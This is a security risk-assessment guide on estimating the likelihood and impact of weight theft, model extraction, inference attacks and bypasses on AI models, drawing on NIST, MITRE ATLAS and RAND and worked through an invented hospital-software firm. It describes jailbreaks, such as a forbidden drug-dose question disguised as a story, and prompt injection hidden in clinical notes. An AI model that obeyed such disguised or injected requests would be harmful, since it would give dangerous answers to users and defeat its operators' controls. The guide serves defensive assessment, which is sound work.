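# Estimating the likelihood and impact of theft, extraction, inference and bypass attacks on AI models

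## What the assessment covers and the terms it uses

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers learned from data. An organization that puts a model into service risks an attack on it. Attackers may steal the model, imitate it, use it to find out about the people in its training data, or get it to do what its builders meant it to refuse. Estimating how likely such attacks are, and how much damage each would do, is a branch of security risk assessment. Much of its vocabulary comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data.

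The official US wording for this task comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes voluntary standards. In July 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) proposed actions for organizations that build or use generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. The document is numbered AI 600-1 and is usually called by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile. In action MS-2.7-001, Autio and colleagues ask organizations to assess the likelihood and magnitude of a list of threats, including model theft, exposure of model weights, and "AI inference, bypass, extraction".

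The threats need to be defined first, because the action names them without defining them and gives no method. Two companies could both report that they had carried out the action, even if one had checked who can access its storage and the other had checked what a customer can obtain through a chat window.

### Weights, data and access

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets. The research organization RAND uses the term for all the learnable parameters that training produces, and stresses how much investment in data, algorithms and computing power goes into them. The weights are stored in one or more files, and anyone who has those files and software that can load them can run the model without the owner's involvement.

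Training data are the examples the model learned from. Few organizations train a large model from scratch. Most that adapt an existing one do so by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a fine-tuned model can carry traces of both the specialized examples and the original ones.

Most users never access the weights directly. They use the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send a request to another and receive an answer. A request to a language model is called a prompt. Weight theft requires access to the file that stores the weights, but an attacker can attempt each of the other attacks with only an API account.

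### The four threats

Take an invented company, the example firm, which sells software to hospitals and has fine-tuned a language model on patient records.

**Weight theft** occurs when an unauthorized party copies the weights, for example when an intruder uses an administrator's password to download the weight file from the firm's cloud storage. **Weight exposure** is wider and covers any case in which an unauthorized person can read the weights, whether or not anyone copies them, such as when an engineer leaves the storage folder open to the public.

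**Model extraction** means recovering a model's parameters or copying its behaviour by querying it, without access to the weight file. For example, a competitor might open a customer account, submit many medical notes and train its own model on the answers. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. It is legitimate when the other model's owner permits it, and companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Distillation without permission is a form of model extraction.

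In **an inference attack**, the attacker deduces facts about a model's training data, or about its users' prompts, from what the model reveals. In membership inference, for example, someone who already has a patient's record might work out from the model's responses that the record was in the fine-tuning data, and therefore that a client hospital had treated that person. In training-data extraction, the attacker gets the model to output a record it memorized in training, so the attacker doesn't need to have the record already.

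**A bypass** gets a model to answer a request it was built to refuse, or gets a classifier to miss an input it was built to detect. A classifier is a model that sorts its inputs into categories, such as fraudulent and genuine. A user of the firm's assistant might get an answer to a forbidden question about drug doses by presenting it as part of a short story.

Two of NIST's terms, "inference" and "extraction", are ambiguous. Engineers commonly use "inference" to mean running a trained model on an input to compute an output. MS-2.7-001 lists it among threats, between exposed weights and bypass, so there it probably means an attack. Both senses can appear together in ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems maintained by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. In the title of one entry, "Exfiltration via ML Inference API", inference means running the model,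 but a technique within that entry is to "infer" who was in the training data. "Extraction" can mean extracting a model or extracting the data inside it. These call for different tests and lead to different losses, so readers can't tell which one an assessment covers if it records only "extraction".

### NIST's classes of attack

NIST defines many of these attacks, but in a different publication from the one that calls for the assessment. The taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025; NIST AI 100-2 E2025) first divides AI systems into predictive ones, which classify or forecast, and generative ones. Within each group, it sorts attacks by the attacker's objective: to disrupt availability, to corrupt the integrity of outputs, to compromise privacy, to attack through the supply chain or, for generative systems only, to misuse the model. Each class of attack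 has an identifier that begins with NISTAML.

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), from the Japan AI Safety Institute, matches its own eleven attack types to NIST's classes and to ATLAS. Most of the correspondences below come from its tables. The placement of weight theft and the grouping under four headings are interpretations.

| Threat | Nearest classes in Vassilev and colleagues | Nearest techniques in MITRE ATLAS |
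|---|---|---|
| Weight theft and exposure | No class of its own; Model Extraction (.031) comes closest | Exfiltration of model artifacts and parameters |
| Model extraction | Model Extraction (.031) | Extract ML Model (T0024.002) |
| Inference attack | Reconstruction (.032), Membership Inference (.033), Property Inference (.034), Leaking information from user interactions (.036), Data Extraction (.038) | Infer Training Data Membership (T0024.000), Invert ML Model (T0024.001), LLM Data Leakage (T0057) |
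| Bypass | Evasion (.022), Black-box Evasion (.025), Prompt Injection (.018) | Evade ML Model (T0015), LLM Jailbreak (T0054) |

Reconstruction attacks rebuild training records or parts of them. Property inference reveals a general trait of the training set, such as the share of patients with a certain disease. Evasion is the older term for bypassing a classifier by altering its input, and black-box evasion does this without knowledge of the model's internals. Prompt injection uses crafted text to override instructions from the model's builder or operator.

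The index lists Model Extraction under the predictive classes but not the generative ones, so someone assessing a language model who checked only the generative list would miss it. Theft of the model file is not listed under either heading. *Model extraction and theft*, from the security-assurance organization HITRUST, covers both, taking from NIST's glossary the aim of extracting a model's architecture and parameters, and from ATLAS the exfiltration of model artifacts to steal intellectual property. The pairing is a reasonable reminder of what the attacker ends up with, but it is better to estimate the likelihoods separately, because securing the storage system does not stop a customer from copying the model's behaviour through the API.

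An assessment may also count one attack several times. The generative index lists Prompt Injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. Kiribuchi and colleagues object that such overlaps make the taxonomy harder to use. They find that Indirect Prompt Injection and Misaligned Outputs describe identical attacks under different objectives, and that Model Poisoning has three identifiers. They sort attacks by technical method instead, which suits an estimate of frequency because an assessor can identify the method from a test or a log. The objective still matters when estimating the loss, because the same injected prompt might produce an embarrassing joke or disclose another user's conversation.

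An assessment of theft, extraction, inference and bypass covers only part of an organization's AI security risk and leaves out much of NIST's taxonomy. It excludes poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data or with the model before deployment, and attacks that make a system slow or expensive to run. It also excludes plain inaccuracy, as Vassilev and colleagues do, because inaccuracy needs no attacker.

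### Risk as probability and magnitude

The Generative AI Profile is a companion to NIST's more general *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Vassilev and colleagues define it in nearly the same way, as the extent to which a possible event threatens a system and the severity of the outcome if it occurs. The "likelihood and magnitude" in MS-2.7-001 are these same two quantities.

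Keeping likelihood and impact separate is useful because one can be high when the other is low. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company expects someone to steal its weights once in a hundred years at a cost of $10 million, and expects a hundred successful bypasses a year at $1,000 each. Both average $100,000 a year, but the company can absorb the bypass losses from month to month, while the theft may happen in the first year and bankrupt it. The word "composite" leaves open whether to combine likelihood and impact by multiplying them or by looking up a cell in a grid of ratings.

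A probability must also refer to a specific event over a specific period. A rating such as "Extraction: likely" specifies neither. It could mean that an attack works when researchers try it, that somebody will try it this year, or that somebody will try it this year and succeed. Only the third is the probability in NIST's definition of risk, and it can be small even when the first is close to certain.

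Magnitude, as NIST uses the term, includes harm to individuals, groups, communities and society as well as to organizations. If an attacker recovers a patient's diagnosis from the example firm's model, the patient suffers a loss that may never appear in the firm's accounts. An assessment that leaves out such losses will rank inference attacks too low.

In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend a level of risk tolerance because, they say, it depends heavily on the context and the application.

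### Why an ordinary security assessment is not enough

Much of ordinary security work also applies to AI models. Permissions, encryption and logs protect a weight file much as they protect a payroll database. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the impact of an attack may depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model. But they hold that the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning opens routes of attack beyond those that threaten traditional software. MITRE's *SAFE-AI*, a guide to choosing and assessing security controls, similarly aims to have assessors identify AI-specific threats systematically.

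Model theft can be hard to notice because the thief takes only a copy. The example firm's model would run as before, and its customers would have no reason to complain. The same is true of any stolen data, but stolen card numbers tend to resurface as fraud, whereas a thief can run a copied model in private for as long as it is useful. So a company that knows of no theft has only weak evidence that none has happened.

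An authorized API query can itself be the attack. Conventional access control determines whether a user may use a service, so it does not stop a competitor who extracts a model through a valid, paid account. Each of the competitor's requests may look like any other customer's. A scan for unpatched software will not find the attack either, because the attacker doesn't need a flaw in the code. Any evidence will come from the pattern across many queries or from tests of how much information can be extracted from the model.

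Finally, a company can reset a stolen password or revoke a key, but it cannot recall a leaked weight file. It cannot update a model on someone else's machine, limit how often it runs or suspend its user, and the new holder can fine-tune it to remove its refusals. One theft can therefore cause losses over several years, and an estimate that includes only the cost of the initial incident will be too low. These losses are partly offset because a stolen model loses commercial value as better ones appear, but patient details that it memorized go out of date more slowly.

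### The assessment within NIST's framework

NIST divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern covers policies and responsibilities and applies at every stage. The other three apply to particular systems and stages of their life. Under Map, an organization establishes what a system is, where it operates and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it analyzes those risks, and under Manage, it decides what to do about them. In MS-2.7-001, MS stands for Measure and 2.7 is the subcategory on security and resilience, which also contains MS-2.7-004 on metrics for security measures. The estimate depends on an inventory made under Map, and it is of little use unless someone acts on it under Manage.

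The framework dates from January 2023, and in August 2026 NIST described a revised version as still in progress. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which concerns the four threats. NIST also released a concept note in April 2026 for a further profile on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

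NIST's newest documents use "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "Artificial Intelligence", while older publications keep the original term. The change follows an executive order, signed by President Trump on September 29, 2026, that replaces the term in federal usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). According to Mondaq's legal commentary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, the order changes the terminology but not the scope of existing federal law.

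The change affects the taxonomy, among other documents. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition for comment until December 18. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), keeps the general arrangement by type of method, stage of attack and attacker's goals. It adds an index of attacks on agentic systems, which use a model to take actions as well as to answer. Because this edition is still a draft, the 2025 identifiers remain the settled ones.

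Two other NIST projects come closer to practical instructions. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft of December 2025 covers securing the components of AI systems, using AI in defence, and thwarting attackers who use AI. The four threats belong to the first of these areas. For each outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework, the draft adds AI-specific considerations and a proposed priority (Mondaq, *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*). These priorities help an organization decide what to attend to first, but the organization still has to work out how often an attack will succeed. NIST (2026) scheduled a working session on changes to the draft for April 28, 2026. The project is now titled NIST's *Cyber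 SI Profile*, and its status is "Reviewing Comments".

The other project concerns control overlays. A control is a specific protective measure, and an overlay adapts NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five use cases, from language-model assistants to groups of agents, and includes model weights among the components it covers. In a January 2026 outline for predictive AI, NIST (2026) proposed labelling each control with the taxonomy's attack identifiers. Its examples include least privilege, which gives each user and program only the access it needs, and preventing exfiltration at the network boundary. NIST intended to issue the first drafts by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year (April to June), but in October the project page still offered only the January outline. The outline is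 for organizations that already have a process for determining their cybersecurity risk, so an organization must estimate its own risk before it uses the overlays.

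## Listing the models, the ways to reach them and the likely attackers

An organization can estimate risk only to assets it knows it has, so the assessment starts with an inventory. The assessor lists, in order, every copy of the weights, every interface through which someone can reach the model, the data behind it, and the people who might attack it. From these lists, the assessor writes threat scenarios, each a single sentence that names an attacker, a route, an asset and a consequence. The assessor later estimates the frequency and loss for each scenario.

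The example firm's product drafts discharge letters, which tell a patient's own doctor what happened in hospital. The firm started from an open-weight language model with 70 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download. It spent $4 million fine-tuning the model on 2 million notes from 400,000 patients. At two bytes per parameter, the fine-tuned weights take up 140 GB. The firm stores them on rented cloud servers, and 300 hospitals use the model through an API. All these figures are invented.

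### Copies of the weights

The firm has copies of the model in places other than the cloud host that runs it, which is where its engineers would probably say the model is. The training cluster, the group of machines that did the fine-tuning, may still hold the finished file and several checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through in case a run fails. A registry stores the released version and often its predecessors. Each serving machine loads its own copy, backups add more, and a contractor who once tested the model may still have it on a laptop. For each copy, the assessor records where it is, who can read it, who runs the storage and when it is due for deletion.

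An assessor can easily forget a copy of a model, and an attacker needs only the worst-protected one. RAND (2024) identified 38 routes by which an attacker could steal the weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. One route is "Additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", and another is vendors with access to information. RAND recommends keeping a central inventory of production models and storing weights on secure servers instead of local devices. An inventory of production models alone would miss checkpoints and any copy on a contractor's laptop. RAND also recommends regular backups, which are sensible but give the assessor more copies to list.

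Interviews with engineers will not reveal every model, so the assessor should also search every storage account the company pays for. A 140 GB model file is easy to notice, but a copy compressed to half a byte per parameter takes only 35 GB and is easier to miss. Some companies fine-tune a public base model by producing an adapter, a much smaller file that holds only the changes. A thief who takes the adapter gets everything the company added and can use it with the public base model.

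The firm can leave its download of the base model off the list. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once its weights are public. The fine-tuned version belongs on the list, even when it is in a test system. In *SAFE-AI*, MITRE advises that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must assume that the model now contains that information and protect it accordingly. Developers usually build software in loosely guarded test systems before moving it to better guarded production systems, so a model fine-tuned on real patient notes may spend its first weeks with too little protection.

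### Interfaces and data

The next list covers the ways to use the model without holding the file. For each interface, the assessor notes who can use it, how many requests they can make and exactly what they receive in return. The outputs affect which attacks are possible, as shown by entries from ATLAS that MITRE reproduces in D3FEND, its catalogue of defensive techniques. *Extract AI Model* notes that text alone is enough for model extraction, which an attacker may use to avoid paying for each query. Some APIs also return probabilities, which indicate how confident the model was in its output. An attacker may use these to reconstruct training data, according to *Invert AI Model*, or for membership inference, according to *Infer Training Data Membership*. Two interfaces to the same model therefore need separate lines if only one returns probabilities.

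Some interfaces return embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text and make it searchable. Embeddings can reveal part of the original text, so they need the same protection as the text. Fine-tuning access lets a customer change the weights of a hosted model and so change what it refuses. Internal tools belong on the list too. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, warn that coding assistants with broad access to a company's code may show restricted information to staff who aren't authorized to see it.

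The example firm's data inventory has three parts: the fine-tuning notes, the base model's training data and any prompt logs. The firm knows its fine-tuning notes well, but it has to trace their copies as carefully as it traces the weights. It knows little about the base model's training data, and MITRE points out that vendors describe such data poorly. Prompt logs are easy to overlook, but they accumulate records of people who were never among the 400,000, because every request from a hospital contains a patient's notes. MITRE reasons that a model running locally cannot leak sensitive information it has merely processed, as long as the model does not change. The logs can still leak that information, and so can the model if an engineer later fine-tunes it on them.

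### Who bears which threat

The way a company gets its model determines how many of these lists it has to fill in. The table compares three positions. Its allocation is an interpretation, and a contract can shift the financial loss between parties.

| Threat | Developer of its own frontier model | Company that fine-tunes an open-weight model | Company that only calls another's API |
|---|---|---|---|
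| Weight theft | Bears all of it | Bears it for the fine-tuned weights; the base model is already public | Falls on the supplier |
| Model extraction | Bears all of it | Bears it for the specialized behaviour | Falls mainly on the supplier |
| Inference attack | Bears it for training data and users' prompts | Bears it for fine-tuning data and users' prompts; the original training data concern the base model's developer | Bears it for the prompts and documents it sends; the training data concern the supplier |
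| Bypass | Bears all of it | Bears it, including where fine-tuning has weakened the base model's refusals | Shares it with the supplier, but answers to its own users |

A company that pays a supplier to fine-tune a model on the company's data belongs in the middle column, even though it never holds the model file.

The example firm is also in the middle column, so its attackers can download the base model and practise on it, a drawback the table doesn't show. MITRE D3FEND's *Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts* covers this technique, in which the attacker builds a stand-in from public pre-trained models and tests attacks on it. Because this doesn't touch the target, it wouldn't appear in the firm's logs. A thief would also have less to do after the theft, because the architecture of a fine-tuned open-weight model is usually public. According to RAND, someone holding stolen weights still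 needs to know the model's architecture and have the computing power to run it.

The customer and the provider also share responsibility for protection. MITRE calls the security controls on AI services "hybrid" because the customer has to implement part of each control and inherits the rest from the provider. It wants the two parts identified exactly. The example firm's host might guard the building and maintain the machines, while the firm decides which accounts can open the storage folder. Those permissions will go unchecked if each assumes the other is checking them.

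### RAND's five grades of attacker

An assessor can describe attackers using the five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, from RAND's 2024 study. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse this scale unchanged. Each level covers operations roughly comparable to, or less capable than, the one described in its row.

| Grade | Staff | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
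| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has access but far fewer resources | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
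| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The grades apply to operations, so one group can appear at several grades. A skilled gang that sends the same malicious email to a million addresses is running an OC1 operation, but if it spends months attacking a bank, that operation could rank higher. RAND treats the grades as thresholds on a continuum and tells readers to pick the best fit. It also had experts estimate how feasible each attack route is at each grade, and based its five security levels partly on those estimates.

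OC3 is an awkward category for estimating how often attacks happen. RAND puts insiders and criminal groups together because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. The evidence about how often each group attacks is quite different, so an assessor should write separate scenarios for them. The OC scale also suits theft better than bypass. A nurse who talks the assistant out of a refusal needs only a login and some patience, so the assessor learns nothing from her budget.

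AI has also made the lower grades harder to apply. In an earlier RAND study, AI assistance did not significantly improve people's performance on offensive cyber tasks. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, find that the AI of April 2026 makes offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise. The definitions don't need to change, since they compare an operation with what a given team could do, but an assessor can no longer assume that a lone amateur will stay at OC1.

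### Choosing the attackers with a motive

Few organizations need to plan for all five grades. For each asset, the assessor asks what an attacker would gain from it and whether they could get the same thing more easily elsewhere.

The gain from stealing a frontier model is large. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, says in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, a podcast interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, that a thief bypasses "at least hundreds of millions of dollars" of expense. Those figures are for 2023 models, but even at that scale an OC4 operation with a $10 million budget would cost far less than training the model.

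The example firm can rank states low as likely attackers mainly because they have other targets. RAND puts the most capable nations at more than 100 OC4 operations a year each, which they have to divide among governments, armies and industries worldwide. An intelligence service might want one patient's records, but a hospital's own database would be an easier place to find them. Cost is a weaker reason. The firm's model cost $4 million on top of a free download, and a state that spent the full OC4 budget to steal it would pay more than twice that. But RAND cautions against relying on such comparisons, because a state that already has the tools pays far less for one more operation than the total cost suggests. The firm drops OC5, keeps OC4 as a remote possibility, and writes down why, so that a reviewer can reopen the question if the firm wins a contract with a military hospital.

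The remaining attackers have ordinary motives. A criminal group could demand money from a company that holds medical data. A competitor could save the $4 million, and an engineer who leaves for that competitor could take the file with them. Hospital staff in a hurry may try to get past a refusal. Amateurs don't need to be interested in the firm, since someone who scans the internet for open storage folders will take whatever they find.

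### Finding missing scenarios with ATLAS and SAFE-AI

People tend to list the attacks they have read about, and MITRE's two catalogues help them find others. In one of them, ATLAS, each column is a tactic (the attacker's aim at one stage, from reconnaissance to impact) and each cell is a technique. The assessor checks whether each technique could work against a copy, interface or dataset in the inventory. If it could and no scenario covers it, the assessor writes a scenario or records a reason for leaving it out.

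The entry on prompt injection would probably alert the example firm to bypass attackers who are not users. The firm first pictured a user typing a forbidden question, but its model also reads clinical notes, and a note may include text from an outside document that contains hidden instructions. Another entry, MITRE D3FEND's *Train Proxy via Replication*, links two of the four threats by describing how an attacker can use an extracted copy of a model to prepare inputs that evade the original. Someone who wants a bypass may therefore begin with model extraction.

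ATLAS changes quickly, so the assessor should record which version they used. The September 2025 release had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with industry partners has helped to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that releases are now monthly. Users can also filter the matrix by maturity, the level of evidence behind a technique. A technique graded "Feasible" has worked in a research or academic setting, which is a reason to consider it but doesn't show how often attackers use it.

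*SAFE-AI* approaches the problem from the defender's side. MITRE divides a system into four elements: the environment (including networks and storage), the platform (the software), the model and the data. For each threat, a table describes the concern, lists relevant controls for the elements and states the residual risk, which remains after those controls are in place. These residual risks are a good source of scenarios. For insecure APIs, MITRE notes that authorized users may abuse their access, so the example firm should consider the staff of 300 hospitals. For sensitive data, it notes that access controls do not deal with insiders. It also notes that accidents can have the same consequences as attacks.

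The table's row on model exposure covers both directly stealing a trained model and building an equivalent copy, and lists the ATLAS technique for exfiltration through an API for both. The assessor should split that row, since the two need separate estimates. RAND's list of 38 routes is a useful supplement for theft because it includes bribes, extortion and armed break-ins.

### The example firm's four scenarios

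A real company would end up with perhaps a dozen scenarios. The example firm keeps one for each threat.

| Threat | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Weight theft | A criminal group uses a stolen administrator's password to copy the fine-tuned weights from the cloud host, and demands money not to publish them. |
| Model extraction | A competitor with a paid customer account collects the model's letters for a large set of notes, trains its own model on them and takes some of the firm's hospitals. |
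| Inference attack | Someone with a hospital employee's login gets the model to output notes it memorized in fine-tuning, and the patients' diagnoses become known. |
| Bypass | A user at a client hospital disguises a forbidden question about drug doses as part of a short story and acts on the answer, and a patient comes to harm. |

These scenarios are more specific than "hackers compromise the AI system", a line that would fit in many risk registers. Nobody can say how often that happens, because it could mean a stolen file or a rude answer. A scenario is specific enough if two people checking the same records a year later would agree on whether it had occurred and how many times. For the bypass, they would also need to know which event to count. The firm counts each forbidden answer that a user obtains and treats harm to a patient as part of the loss, since most such answers will hurt nobody.

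A scenario can also be too detailed. If the first scenario named a particular gang and a particular administrator, its probability would be close to zero, and the firm would need hundreds more like it to cover the same risk. The firm can reasonably group attacks when the same controls would stop them and the same records would help to estimate their frequency. Theft by one of the cloud host's technicians therefore needs a separate line, because a stronger password would not prevent it.

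## Choosing between ratings and probabilities

Once the example firm has written its scenarios, it has to estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. It can rate them in words such as "low" and "high", look up a published score, or estimate how many times a year the event will happen and how much money the firm will lose each time. Ratings are the quickest, but whether they are good enough depends on what the firm wants to use them for.

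### Ratings on an ordered scale

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) uses five ratings from very low to very high. The scale is ordinal, so it ranks "high" as worse than "moderate" but doesn't define how much worse.

For a deliberate attack, the assessor rates how likely an attacker is to try, considering their capability, intent and choice of targets. The assessor then rates how likely an attempt is to cause harm, considering the system's weaknesses. NIST combines the two ratings into an overall likelihood as follows.

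| Likelihood of an attempt | Harm if attempted: very high | High | Moderate | Low | Very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | Very high | High | Moderate | Low |
| High | Very high | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Low | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low | Very low |
| Very low | Low | Low | Low | Very low | Very low |

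Finally, the assessor rates the impact, on a scale from negligible effects to several severe or catastrophic ones, and reads the level of risk from another table. Suppose the example firm's assessor rates the likelihood of an attempt on its weights as moderate and the likelihood that an attempt causes harm as low (both ratings are invented). The overall likelihood is then low, and the risk is low even if the impact is high. If a colleague rates the likelihood of harm as moderate, the overall likelihood and the risk both become moderate. The assessor and the colleague may disagree about the facts or only about what "low" means, and a reviewer can't tell which from the finished table.

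NIST also attaches numbers to the ratings: 0 to 4 for very low, 5 to 20 for low, 21 to 79 for moderate, 80 to 95 for high and 96 to 100 for very high. NIST explains in a footnote that these are scores based on evidence, experience and judgement, not likelihoods in the statistical sense, so a score of 50 does not mean a 50% chance. In NIST's table, a moderate likelihood of an attempt and a moderate likelihood that it causes harm combine to make a moderate overall likelihood. If each were a 25% probability, multiplying them would give about 6%, which falls in the range for low.

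NIST does give frequencies for errors and accidents. Very low means less than once in ten years, moderate means one to ten times a year, and very high means more than 100 times a year. The example firm could use this scale for an engineer who leaves a storage folder open, because NIST lists incorrect privilege settings among its accidental events. The scale for attacks has no frequencies, so very different bypass risks can get the same rating. Attempts are "almost certain" whether users make five a year or 50,000. If 1% succeed, that means one success in 20 years or 500 a year, but an assessor who rates each attempt as very unlikely to cause harm gets an overall likelihood of low in both cases.

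### Severity scores and EPSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. An assessor answers a fixed set of questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network, whether they need an account first, and how much they could read, change or disable. A formula turns the answers into a score. The base score is the same for every company that runs the software, and it doesn't estimate how often attackers will exploit the flaw.

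OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing a scoring system for AI called AIVSS. According to *Decoding the Future of AI Security* (Huang), it complements CVSS with metrics for a system's autonomy, manipulation of its goals and weaknesses that arise when several agents work together. Version 0.8 came out on March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). OWASP presents the score as one input to NIST's Measure function, which can then inform a decision to keep using an agentic system, limit its features or withdraw it. The example firm's model only drafts letters, so the extra metrics matter less for it than for an agent that could change a prescription.

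Empirical Security's *EPSS Model* defines the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) as a daily estimate of the probability that somebody will observe exploitation of a software flaw within the next 30 days. An assessor looks up the flaw by its CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known software flaws.

Severity is a poor guide to exploitation. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, a rule of fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would select 50.7% of about 239,000 flaws, or roughly 121,000. Attackers exploit around 12,000 in a month. Even if the rule selected all of those, about nine in ten repairs would fix flaws that nobody was seen exploiting that month. Empirical Security sells support for EPSS, so it has an interest in this comparison, but the conclusion depends only on the three counts.

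For the example firm, EPSS can help with one part of one scenario, the software on the servers that hold the weights. Its scores cover exploitation anywhere in the world, so the firm still has to judge whether an attacker would target its servers. EPSS scores only vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, so it doesn't cover a stolen password, a patient's note that the model memorized, or a short story that gets past a refusal.

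### Rates and ranges

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for expressing risk in quantities. FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* shows that it starts from the same two estimates as NIST's ratings: how often attacks happen, and how likely an attack is to cause a loss. Because both are numbers, the assessor can multiply them:

annual rate = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds

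Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 40 attempts a year to steal a company's model weights and that one attempt in 2,000 succeeds. The annual rate is 0.02, or an average of one theft every 50 years. The assessor estimates the loss from a theft separately. Because that loss is uncertain, the estimate is a range, perhaps $1 million to $15 million with a mean of $5 million. The expected annual loss is 0.02 × $5 million, or $100,000.

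An annual rate, unlike a probability, can be greater than one. If events happen independently at a steady rate r, the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−r). At a rate of 0.02 this is almost exactly 2%, so the distinction hardly matters for rare events. At a rate of 3 it is 95%, and the rate is more useful because the company will pay for about three events a year.

Attempts and successes must be counted in the same unit. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by SaferAI, had to choose a unit for phishing, because a campaign may send thousands of emails but the study defines an attack as having only one target. It counts attacks and gives the preparations for the campaign a 100% chance of success. A company that counted campaigns but used the success rate of a single email would underestimate its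 annual rate a thousandfold or more.

### What a risk matrix hides

Many organizations present their ratings in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other, coloured from green to red. If one cell covers likelihoods of 10 to 30% a year and losses of $1 million to $10 million, an 11% chance of losing $1.1 million gets the same colour as a 29% chance of losing $9 million. Their expected annual losses are $121,000 and $2.61 million, about a 22-fold difference. A control that cost $200,000 a year and removed the risk entirely would be well worth buying for the larger risk but not for the smaller.

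The matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. If the likelihood of the smaller loss rises from 11% to 31%, its expected annual loss becomes $341,000, which is still less than a seventh of $2.61 million. But the rise moves it into the next likelihood band, which many matrices colour as more urgent.

Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such problems are general. By his account, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. He found that matrices do worst when frequent events tend to cause small losses and rare events large ones, and that decisions based on them can then be worse than random. The four threats roughly fit this pattern, since bypasses are frequent and mostly cost little, while a theft of weights may never happen but would cost millions.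 Cox also objected that two people can rate the same risk differently, because choosing a category for an uncertain loss takes judgement. He advised using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements built into them.

NIST acknowledges that assessment results may be very coarse, and that a risk on the border between two levels must be assigned to one of them, which can significantly affect its priority. When too many risks end up at the same level, it suggests asking, among other things, what the total loss would be if the event happened more than once, which can only be answered with a quantity.

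Ratings and probabilities for attacks on AI models rest on the same thin evidence. People who prefer ratings say this evidence cannot support a probability, so a figure such as 2.3% a year is a guess that looks like a measurement. They have a point, since Murray and colleagues had trouble finding data even on ordinary cybercrime. Attackers publish little, victims can report only the attacks they detect, and different sources give widely divergent values for the same statistic. But someone who chooses "low" is guessing too, and a colleague cannot easily argue with the guess because "low" has no definite meaning. SaferAI's researchers argue similarly that publishing their own uncertain figures lets experts find exactly where they disagree.

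Assessors can avoid false precision by giving a probability as a range, such as "between 0.5% and 10% a year". If the ranges for two risks overlap almost entirely, the firm can also see that it has no good reason to rank one above the other. Rating the risks with different colours would hide this.

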